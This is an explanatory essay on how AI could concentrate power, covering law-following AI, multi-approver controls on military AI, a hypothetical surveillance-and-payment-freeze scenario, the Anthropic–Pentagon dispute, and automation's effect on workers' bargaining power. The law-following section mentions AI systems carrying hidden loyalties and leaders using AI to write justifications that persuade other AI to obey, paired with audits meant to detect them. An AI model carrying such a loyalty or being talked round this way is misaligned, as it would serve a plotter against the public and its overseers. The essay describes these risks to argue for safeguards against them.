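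Cheap drones also arm a government's opponents. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, resistance groups fitted commercial drones with explosives and used them in a large offensive in October 2023 that captured hundreds of army posts. The army then acquired many more drones and jammers, and retook some towns in 2025, partly because China put pressure on the rebels. The army also began conscripting young people in 2024, so it still needed soldiers despite having drones.

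Autonomous weapons could spread in the same way. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, says in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build them. Wider access makes it harder for one group to monopolise force, but civilians may suffer from both sides' drones. It also wouldn't help much in the situation that worries Forethought most, where one group's AI is so far ahead that nobody else's drones can compete.

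### Would a law-abiding robot have obeyed Honecker?

Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and developers could train AI to do the same. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should be designed to obey a broad set of laws, so that they do not become "henchmen" who break the law for whoever commands them. Forethought also recommends this, and that AI be required to refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty in an AI system. Some developers, including Anthropic, already restrict military uses of their models.

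A machine designed to refuse illegal orders could be more reliable than a frightened conscript, since it has no family to threaten. But it would have to apply the law while people still disagree about what the law requires. A machine asked to enforce Canada's emergency orders in 2022 would have had to classify them as lawful or unlawful long before the public inquiry and the courts reached opposite conclusions about the emergency. Forethought sees a similar difficulty in a constitutional crisis, and adds that military leaders could use AI to write legal justifications that persuade other AI to obey.

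Requiring machines to obey the law is also a weak safeguard where the law is repressive. The march in Leipzig was unauthorised, and the authorities had threatened to prosecute participants. A machine that followed East German law might have helped to break up the march. The militiamen who stayed at home may have had reasons unrelated to the law, such as fear, sympathy or the belief that the government was finished. Rules against attacking unarmed people would cover this case better than a general duty to follow the law.

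A leader may try to remove the rules, whatever they are. Forethought therefore recommends that independent auditors test models in many situations and examine their training data for hidden loyalties. A military that trains its own models could keep auditors out, so a legislature would have to guarantee their access.

### How many approvals would be enough?

Forethought proposes that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or need approval from several senior officers, and judges could perhaps veto those orders. This would bring back some of the people whom automation had removed, and the calculation about obedient commanders shows how much those people could help.

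If an unlawful order needs approval from three people, and each would independently refuse with probability 0.1, it gets through 73 percent of the time. If each would refuse with probability 0.5, it gets through 12.5 percent of the time. Even with 12 approvers, a refusal probability of 0.1 would let the order through 28 percent of the time, more than twice as often as with three approvers at 0.5. If the president can dismiss all the approvers, their refusals are hardly independent.

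A rule that requires more than one person to launch a weapon can still fail to restrain a leader. In American nuclear missile crews, two officers must act together to launch, so neither can start a war alone. But the president alone can order a launch, and the crew checks only that the order is authentic. For such a rule to restrain a leader's use of military AI, at least some approvers would have to judge whether the order is lawful, and the weapons would have to be technically unable to act without their approval.

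Approvals take time, which soldiers under attack may not have. A country could require approvals only for large deployments on its own territory, where a coup would take place and where an army rarely needs to attack within seconds. Buying AI from several developers would also help protect against hidden loyalties and shared software flaws, because a plotter would have to corrupt more than one system. But using several suppliers would cost more and make the systems harder to connect, and an army in a hurry may settle for one.

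## What changes when one company or government holds several of these controls?

Each control has limits on its own. A police database can show who organised a march but cannot keep her at home, and a bank willing to freeze accounts still needs to know whose to freeze. A company or government with several controls can overcome these limits. It can use data to identify a person, an algorithm to classify her, a payment block to punish her, and the threat of force to deter her from resisting. It can also back a single demand with several threats at once, as in the economics of joint threats.

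### The bus driver's frozen account

In an invented country, the government has postponed an election. About 40,000 people march in the capital every Saturday, and Maria, a bus driver, runs one of the chat groups that plan the route.

1. *Data.* The interior ministry orders the phone companies to list every phone near the square. People have to show identification to buy a phone number, so the ministry gets 40,000 names.
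2. *Classification.* A language model reads these people's public posts, as well as messages from groups that informants have joined. It ranks everyone by how much they seem to organise, and the ministry picks the top 400.
3. *Payment.* Banks and payment apps freeze the 400 accounts. A message tells Maria that hers will reopen if she stays away from the square for three months, and her phone's location will show whether she does.
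4. *Force.* If 360 people give in, the police have to stop only forty. Cameras and drones look for their faces, and officers detain them on their way to the march.

The first three steps leave much less for the police to do. Officers who might refuse to attack a crowd have less reason to object to stopping one bus driver at a tram stop. The freeze also produces new data. Whoever pays Maria's rent while her account is frozen is probably a friend, and the model can include that friend in next week's ranking. Mistakes also pass from step to step. If the model has confused Maria with someone else, her bank won't notice, because the ministry sends it only a name.

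The table shows what could interrupt each step.

| Step | A court | An employee | A rival supplier | A technical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Demands a warrant for each person | Leaks the order to a journalist | Helps only if the order doesn't cover it | A phone left at home gives no location |
| Classification | Rejects a score as evidence | Reports that the list is full of errors | May do the work if the first developer refuses | The model can't read encrypted chats |
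| Payment | Suspends the freeze | Delays it and asks for a legal basis | A bank outside the ministry's reach keeps serving her | Nobody can block cash from a distance |
| Force | Orders her release | Lets her through | May sell the drones if the first maker refuses | Cameras miss covered faces |

Competition between suppliers can help either Maria or the ministry. She can use a second bank, and the ministry can turn to a second AI developer if the first one refuses. If one company ran the phone network, the model and the payment app, the ministry would need only that company's consent, and Maria would have no other provider to switch to. Even under common ownership, though, engineers would have to link the records, and someone would have to be willing to use them against her.

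### Elon Musk's companies

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, bought the social platform X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX therefore owns a leading AI developer, a large social platform and Starlink. Tesla, which Musk also runs, remains separate.

| Part | Status | Connection with the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, the AI model | In use; xAI also sells computing | Learns from public posts on X and answers questions there |
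| X, the social platform | In use | Ranks posts with a model derived from Grok |
| Starlink, the satellite network | In use | Same owner, but no known use of X or Grok data to decide who gets service |
| X Money, the payment service | In a staff test in February 2026, with a wider launch planned | Part of X, but relies on Visa |
| Tesla's cars and humanoid robots | Cars on sale; robots in development | Separate company, but offers Grok in its cars |

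Only Grok and X are closely integrated. Together they can influence what users read and how an assistant explains it, as Grok's remarks about South Africa showed. Starlink can also cut off an internet connection, but nobody has documented Musk's companies using the social platform, the satellites and the payment service together against one person. Such combined use is a forecast, and it would require X Money to become much harder to replace than a new payment app usually is.

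Owning several businesses can also expose one to pressure over what another does. In August 2024 a Brazilian supreme court judge froze Starlink's local bank accounts to cover fines that X had refused to pay. Starlink at first refused to block X for its Brazilian customers, but complied within days. The court took about 18 million reais from the two companies, and X returned to Brazil in October after obeying the court's orders.

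The US government has found it harder to put pressure on Musk because it depends on SpaceX. During a public quarrel in June 2025, President Trump suggested ending Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, but took this back within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel.

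### China's government and its platforms

In China, private companies run many of the services, but the government can give all of them orders. Tencent's WeChat combines messages, payments and small apps for services from taxis to public services. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Since 2018, WeChat Pay and Alipay have had to route payments involving bank accounts through a clearing house that the central bank oversees. The state bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and received one of its three board seats. The e-CNY gives the government another payment channel.

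Chinese companies have sometimes resisted sharing data with the state. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to give customers' loan data to a state-backed credit agency. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alipay's owner, days after its founder Jack Ma had criticised them. By September 2021, Ant's consumer lending service was sharing data with the central bank's credit database. Regulators had ordinary reasons to worry about Ant's lending, so the episode wasn't only a punishment. But it suggests that a large platform in China can delay sharing data with the state more easily than it can refuse to.

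China has no single national "social credit" score for every citizen, though popular accounts often describe one. The best-documented national penalty is a blacklist of people who have failed to obey court judgments, such as orders to repay a debt. Airlines and railways check the list, and by mid-2019 it had blocked about 27 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 6 million to buy high-speed train tickets.

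The Chinese state has integrated the identity number, payment clearing and, most importantly, the authority to give orders. Ministries, cities and companies still hold many records separately, and officials have to match them for a particular purpose, as they did with the bank depositors in Zhengzhou. Musk's businesses have one owner but must obey courts and regulators in many countries, while China's platforms have many owners and no independent court to appeal to. The Chinese arrangement would remove more of the obstacles in Maria's case.

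### Anthropic's two limits

A company in a democracy can at least try to refuse its government. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department's work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the department used the model or switch it off.

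That autumn the department demanded Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible some kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential.

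Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies such as the Treasury began removing Claude at once. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. One concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic challenged the first designation in California and the second in Washington. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in the California case on 26 March. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend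 the other designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had retreated from its main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after installation. Lin noted that on 4 March, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still negotiating a contract with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close".

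On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Training Claude to refuse certain tasks could therefore count as manipulating it, even if Anthropic meant well. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor whose restrictions it disliked.

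The courts could disagree about what "supply chain risk" means because they were reading different laws. They also disagreed about why the government had acted. Judge Lin attributed the measures before her to Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that the designation before it resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

The department may therefore remove Claude from its own systems and ban contractors from using it in their work for the department. Mondaq explains that contractors aren't necessarily barred from using Claude in unrelated business, and that Lin's injunction against the broader measures remains in force. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government "only had to win once" to create legal risks for contractors.

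On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

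### Elected control against a supplier's freedom

The government's best argument is that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Congress and the courts decide which military actions are lawful. A supplier that adds its own limits takes part of that decision away from them, and its model could refuse a task during an operation in which soldiers rely on it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing. European governments have a similar worry about American cloud services.

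Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe, especially when it knows how the product fails. The limits had applied for about two years without the department treating them as a security risk. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin accepted that the department may choose any supplier, so it could have kept full control of its operations by buying from another company.

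The principle of elected control gives the department a good reason to stop buying Claude, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Anthropic's position would also be weaker if no other developer could do an essential job, because its refusal would then be close to a veto.

A company's refusal is a limited check on the state. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that had never raised its concerns. Axios reported that month that Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" terms. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the military continued to use Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Anthropic's two limits were only contractual, so they couldn't have stopped a user determined to ignore them. The dispute doesn't show that the department planned either of the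 uses Anthropic prohibited.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers. It feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, yet it sold shares to the public that November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic threatened some of its other sales, until a court blocked the ban. A smaller company that depended mainly on military contracts might have given in before a court could intervene.

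The refusal did force a public argument about uses that might otherwise have remained contract details. Congress could settle it by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind every supplier and the department itself, regardless of who runs Anthropic.

### How likely do experts think it is?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks, including "power centralization". They estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm at each of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, by late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm to democracy or privacy across a whole civilisation.

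The panel placed power centralisation among the five most severe risks. On average, its members gave the risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, even if governments and companies adopted pragmatic measures against it. Catastrophic harm includes both "authoritarian lock-in" and a large enough financial loss, so this estimate is not the chance of permanent disempowerment as Stead and Hobbs define it. The researchers acknowledge that these harms may not be equally bad.

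The spread of opinion is harder to judge. For dangerous AI capabilities, one of the other top risks, the average chance of catastrophe without new measures was 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. That interval shows how precisely the study measured the average, and individual experts could disagree far more. The 272 experts' estimates were also not independent, because the study used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own.

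The percentages look high when taken together. Without new measures, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap, so the implied figure is lower. Some experts may also have interpreted "catastrophic" loosely. The researchers describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and the ranking is probably more informative than the percentages. With pragmatic measures, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 percent, and power centralisation was one of them.

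## What bargaining power do people lose if AI does their work?

Anthropic could bargain with the Pentagon because it sold something the Pentagon wanted. Most people will never bargain with a government on their own, but together they supply things that governments and companies can't do without. If AI supplied those things instead, people would lose bargaining power even if nobody intended that.

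### Labour, taxes, spending and consent

A worker's bargaining power depends on how much her employer would lose if she left. Suppose an accountant brings in $100,000 a year for her firm, and the firm could make $40,000 a year with a replacement, after paying for the replacement. The firm will pay her at most $60,000 a year to stay. If cheap AI raises what the firm could make without her to $90,000, that limit falls to $10,000, even though she works as well as before.

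Governments need taxes, which they collect largely from people's earnings and purchases, and companies need people's spending. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Most people can spend and pay taxes only because somebody pays them to work, so a fall in the value of their labour would also affect their spending and the taxes they pay.

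Rulers also need *consent*, here meaning only that most people obey the law and pay their taxes without being forced. No government has had enough police to compel everybody, and the police may refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that relying on their people for money and soldiers made states more responsive to them.

### How losses at work could spread

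Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions serving them. People exercise explicit control when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because an institution that can't function without people has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. A government that hopes to tax skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, even if it doesn't care about its citizens.

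AI could weaken both kinds of influence without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Employers also pay social contributions for human workers and must follow safety rules that don't apply to software. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them spend years learning it, which makes the machines harder to compete with.

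As tax revenue shifted from wages to AI profits, the government would have less to lose by neglecting its citizens. Automated surveillance and policing would also make their protests less threatening. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined its followers.

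Losses in one area could then cause losses in the others. A company made rich by automation can lobby for lighter rules and pay for campaigns that present automation as progress. Lighter rules let it replace more workers, who then have less money to support a union, a newspaper or a political party. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence the law and public attitudes.

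People might become richer than they are today while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford necessities.

The argument is about incentives, which other forces can outweigh. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The tobacco industry was powerful, but scientists, courts and voters eventually forced it to accept much stricter rules. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those scientists, judges and voters still had influence of their own, and that AI could weaken all of them at once. That answer depends on AI replacing people across most of society, which remains a forecast.

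### Is AI income like oil income?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future government funded by AI profits with a *rentier state*, which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its people's work. A rentier state needs workers to extract and ship the oil, but gains little by educating everyone else. Drago and Laine expect AI to create the same incentive in companies and governments, and call this the "intelligence curse".

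One suggested way to tell whether people are losing bargaining power is to track how much government revenue comes from taxing companies. Company taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to rely on taxing AI companies as heavily as these two rely on oil, their governments would depend much less on ordinary taxpayers.

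The evidence on oil is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. He proposed three reasons: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for repression, and it brings in wealth without moving people into the skilled jobs that tend to make them politically active.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged such findings in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing Saudi Arabia with Sweden can't separate the effect of oil from the effects of their other differences. A badly governed country may also depend on oil because no other industry can thrive there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, using records going back to 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew.

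Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that looking at the long period as a whole obscures a change. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry. Andersen and Ross argue that oil wealth made dictatorships less likely to become democracies only after that takeover. If they are right, a resource protects a ruler when the ruler collects the income. A country whose citizens pay American companies for AI would have fewer taxable wages and a new import to pay for, and its government would not be rich in AI income.

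Rulers with similar oil incomes have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers pay for welfare when they fear a revolt. Omanis may therefore have had bargaining power even though the government didn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones.

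Together, the studies give more reason to worry that AI income would help existing autocrats stay in power than that it would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades, with a competent and fairly honest civil service, before it found oil. It saved much of the oil income in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway still needed its people to work, fight and run the government as it grew rich, so we can't infer from its example how a democracy would fare if machines did all three.

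### Wages when machines can do the work

A machine *complements* workers when it makes their labour more valuable, as a spreadsheet does for an accountant who still has to advise clients. It *substitutes* for workers when an employer can use it in their place, as the accountant's employer could if the software also gave the advice.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens as machines become able to do every task that people can, which is how they define artificial general intelligence (AGI). They divide all work into tiny tasks. Machines can do a share Φ of these as well as people can, and only people can do the rest. All the tasks are needed together, so whatever is in short supply holds back the whole economy. With K units of capital, such as machines and computers, and L units of labour, the paper's standard settings give this output:

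Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

A stands for general productivity. The formula holds while labour is scarce, meaning Φ/(1 − Φ) is below K/L. Beyond that point, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks require, so some have to compete with machines. Output becomes A × (K + L), and every worker earns only what one more unit of capital would earn.

The paper starts with A = 0.5, K = 4.6 and L = 1, which matches an economy where labour receives about two-thirds of income. The table shows the formulas' results for further automation.

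| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 4.6 | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 82% | 4.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 82% | 9.2 | 4.75 | 1.44 | 30% |

If automation rises from 61 to 82 percent of tasks while capital stays the same, the economy grows by nearly a third but wages fall by almost two-thirds, even though people are still needed for 18 percent of tasks. If capital then doubles, labour becomes scarce again and wages recover, but labour's share of income stays below half its original level. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

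Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, wages keep rising and output grows by about 2 percent a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. If machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth future, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages fall but begin to recover around the ninth year.

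The model assumes that people and machines are equally productive at any task a machine can do. It also assumes that one typical household owns all the capital, so the household gains more as an owner than it loses in wages. Real families who live mainly on wages would not have this protection.

### Would comparative advantage keep people employed?

AI could be better than people at everything and still leave them some work, as long as computing power is scarce and has more valuable uses. Economists call this comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her time is worth more in court.

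Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that people may keep working after AGI, but that nobody would pay them more than the cost of the computing that could do the same work. If the computing needed to do a bookkeeper's work costs $8,000 a year, a bookkeeper can earn at most $8,000 a year. In his model, wages stay positive and are higher on average than before AGI, but labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that computing power grows without limit.

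Economists discussing the paper on Empiricrafting, a newsletter, thought labour's share of income would probably stay above zero for centuries because there is work people want other people to do. For bargaining, the cap on wages matters more than the dispute over the distant future. A well-paid bookkeeper would have little leverage if her employer could replace her tomorrow for the same money. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect jobs to survive, but workers have leverage only if losing them would be costly for their employers.

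### Fewer openings for the young

The clearest sign of change so far is in hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do or help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three rose by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups.

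Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Employment fell where people used AI mainly to automate tasks, and held steady or rose where they used it mainly to help workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education.

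Studies elsewhere disagree about who is affected. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14 percent fall since 2022 in full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations. The EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on young people across the 27 member states. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that in France, the credit insurer Coface and a research group found that vacancies grew more slowly in exposed occupations at every level of experience.

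Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the monthly hiring rate for young Canadians fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in the jobs least exposed to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs that AI could more easily replace. This suggests that something else, such as tariffs or rapid population growth, made it harder for young people to find work.

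In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job may take another job, which leaves the unemployment rate unchanged.

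People who lose a job exposed to AI may find it harder to recover. Goldman Sachs estimated that since 2025 they have taken about a month longer to find work than other dismissed workers, according to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026). The bank had to infer whether AI was involved from workers' occupation and industry, because the official survey has no question about it.

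The loss of bargaining power falls mainly on applicants, not on workers in general. The payroll study found that employers had adjusted the number of workers more than their basic pay, so people who already have jobs have mostly kept their bargaining position. A young person who never gets a first job can't gain the experience that employers still want.

### Can AI researchers slow their own employers?

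AI researchers have more bargaining power than almost any other employees, and they may be among the first to lose it. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement's website later listed 1,171 signatories. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

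The statement is a poor test of whether staff can restrain an unwilling employer. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The signatories also made no threats. They asked the US government to act partly because no company wants to slow down alone.

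Employees would put more pressure on a company by threatening to leave. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that a dozen top researchers could force a company to negotiate, because each is worth tens of millions of dollars and almost impossible to replace. Employees of rival companies could also agree to oppose the same dangerous project, which would attract less attention from competition authorities than an agreement between the companies themselves. *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, adds that companies already fear losing staff and recruits who decide the companies are "the bad guys".

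This leverage would shrink as AI took over more of the research. A company that needs a thousand researchers has to worry about what they think, but one that needs twenty can choose people who agree with its leaders. Researchers who want independent audits or protection for whistleblowers therefore have a reason to demand them before their work is automated. If they wait for clear proof of danger, the advances that provide it could also make them replaceable.

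### Votes and property without wages

Pensioners have no employer to bargain with, yet politicians court them because they vote. Pensioners also still own their savings. If votes and property rights protect retired people, they might protect everyone else whose labour loses its value.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while mattering less. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. A government that needed little from its citizens would risk less by restricting their rights. Pensioners also live in a country that still depends on its workers, soldiers and officials, and any ruler who cancelled elections would need many of those people to cooperate.

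The reply shows that rights would be less secure, but not that people would lose them. Voters can also use their rights to protect the value of labour. Korinek and Suh find that if a society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation can also raise wages, but it sacrifices a growing amount of output. People in a dictatorship have no effective vote to use this way, so they would lose more if the ruler stopped needing their work.

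### Could shared ownership replace wages?

If most income goes to the owners of machines, people could live on that income by owning some of the machines. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a dividend, build up a public fund, or give each citizen shares.

Norway's government aims to spend about 3 percent of its sovereign wealth fund each year, or roughly $9,000 per person, which is far less than a typical Norwegian wage. A fund that replaced wages would need to own a much larger share of the economy, although rapid growth from AI would make that easier.

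Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution moves the problem from the market to the state. A government that taxes workers depends on them for revenue. If those workers came to live on government payments instead, they would lose that leverage, and the government would gain leverage over them. If it paid them in programmable money, it could also decide what they may buy.

Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needs lawmakers' approval each year, like other spending. Alaskans could vote against the politicians responsible, but they had no legal right to the full amount.

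Shares that people own individually would be harder to take away, since the government would have to seize property instead of passing a smaller budget. They could also give people a vote in how AI companies behave. But poor people might have to sell their shares in an emergency, and a few buyers could end up with most of them. A rule against selling would prevent this, but people then couldn't sell their main asset when they most need the money.

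Any of these schemes would take money or control from the owners of AI companies, who can afford to resist. Workers and taxpayers have the best chance of winning a share while companies and governments still need their work.

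## Can people live outside these systems?

Someone who doesn't want to depend on banks, AI companies or government databases could try to avoid them by paying in cash, filing her taxes on paper and refusing to own a smartphone. Her refusal can't put pressure on anyone unless she is able to live without the services she gives up.

Some alternatives don't depend on other people's choices. A person who distrusts an AI company can run an open-weight model on her own computer. But she can pay in cash only if shops take it and banks supply it, and that depends on how many other people still use it.

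### When a shop refuses cash

Suppose a shop sells goods worth 1,000,000 euros a year at a margin of 30 percent, and handling cash costs it 6,000 euros a year. If the shop refused cash and lost every cash customer, it would lose 30 cents of profit on each euro of cash sales. Accepting cash therefore pays as long as cash sales are at least 20,000 euros, or 2 percent of the total. But most people who pay in cash also carry a card. If the shop would lose only a fifth of its cash sales, the threshold rises to 10 percent:

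minimum cash share = cost of handling cash / (total sales × margin × fraction of cash sales lost)

6,000 / (1,000,000 × 0.3 × 1) = 2%

6,000 / (1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.2) = 10%

In *Cashless Society*, Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf (2017) proposed a similar model to predict when Swedish shops would stop taking cash. They assumed that a shop would lose all its cash sales, which gives the lower threshold.

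Suppose a town has five such shops. They differ only in the share of cash sales they would lose by refusing cash, so their thresholds are 10, 8, 5, 4 and 2 percent. Cash has just fallen to 9.5 percent of sales in every shop, perhaps because a cash machine closed, so the first shop stops taking it. People then have fewer places to spend cash, so they carry less of it, and the cash share falls in the other four shops. The table compares two assumptions about how far it falls each time a shop stops taking cash.

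| Shops still taking cash | Next shop stops below | Cash share, if each refusal cuts it by a quarter | Cash share, if each refusal cuts it by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 4% | – | 2.8% |
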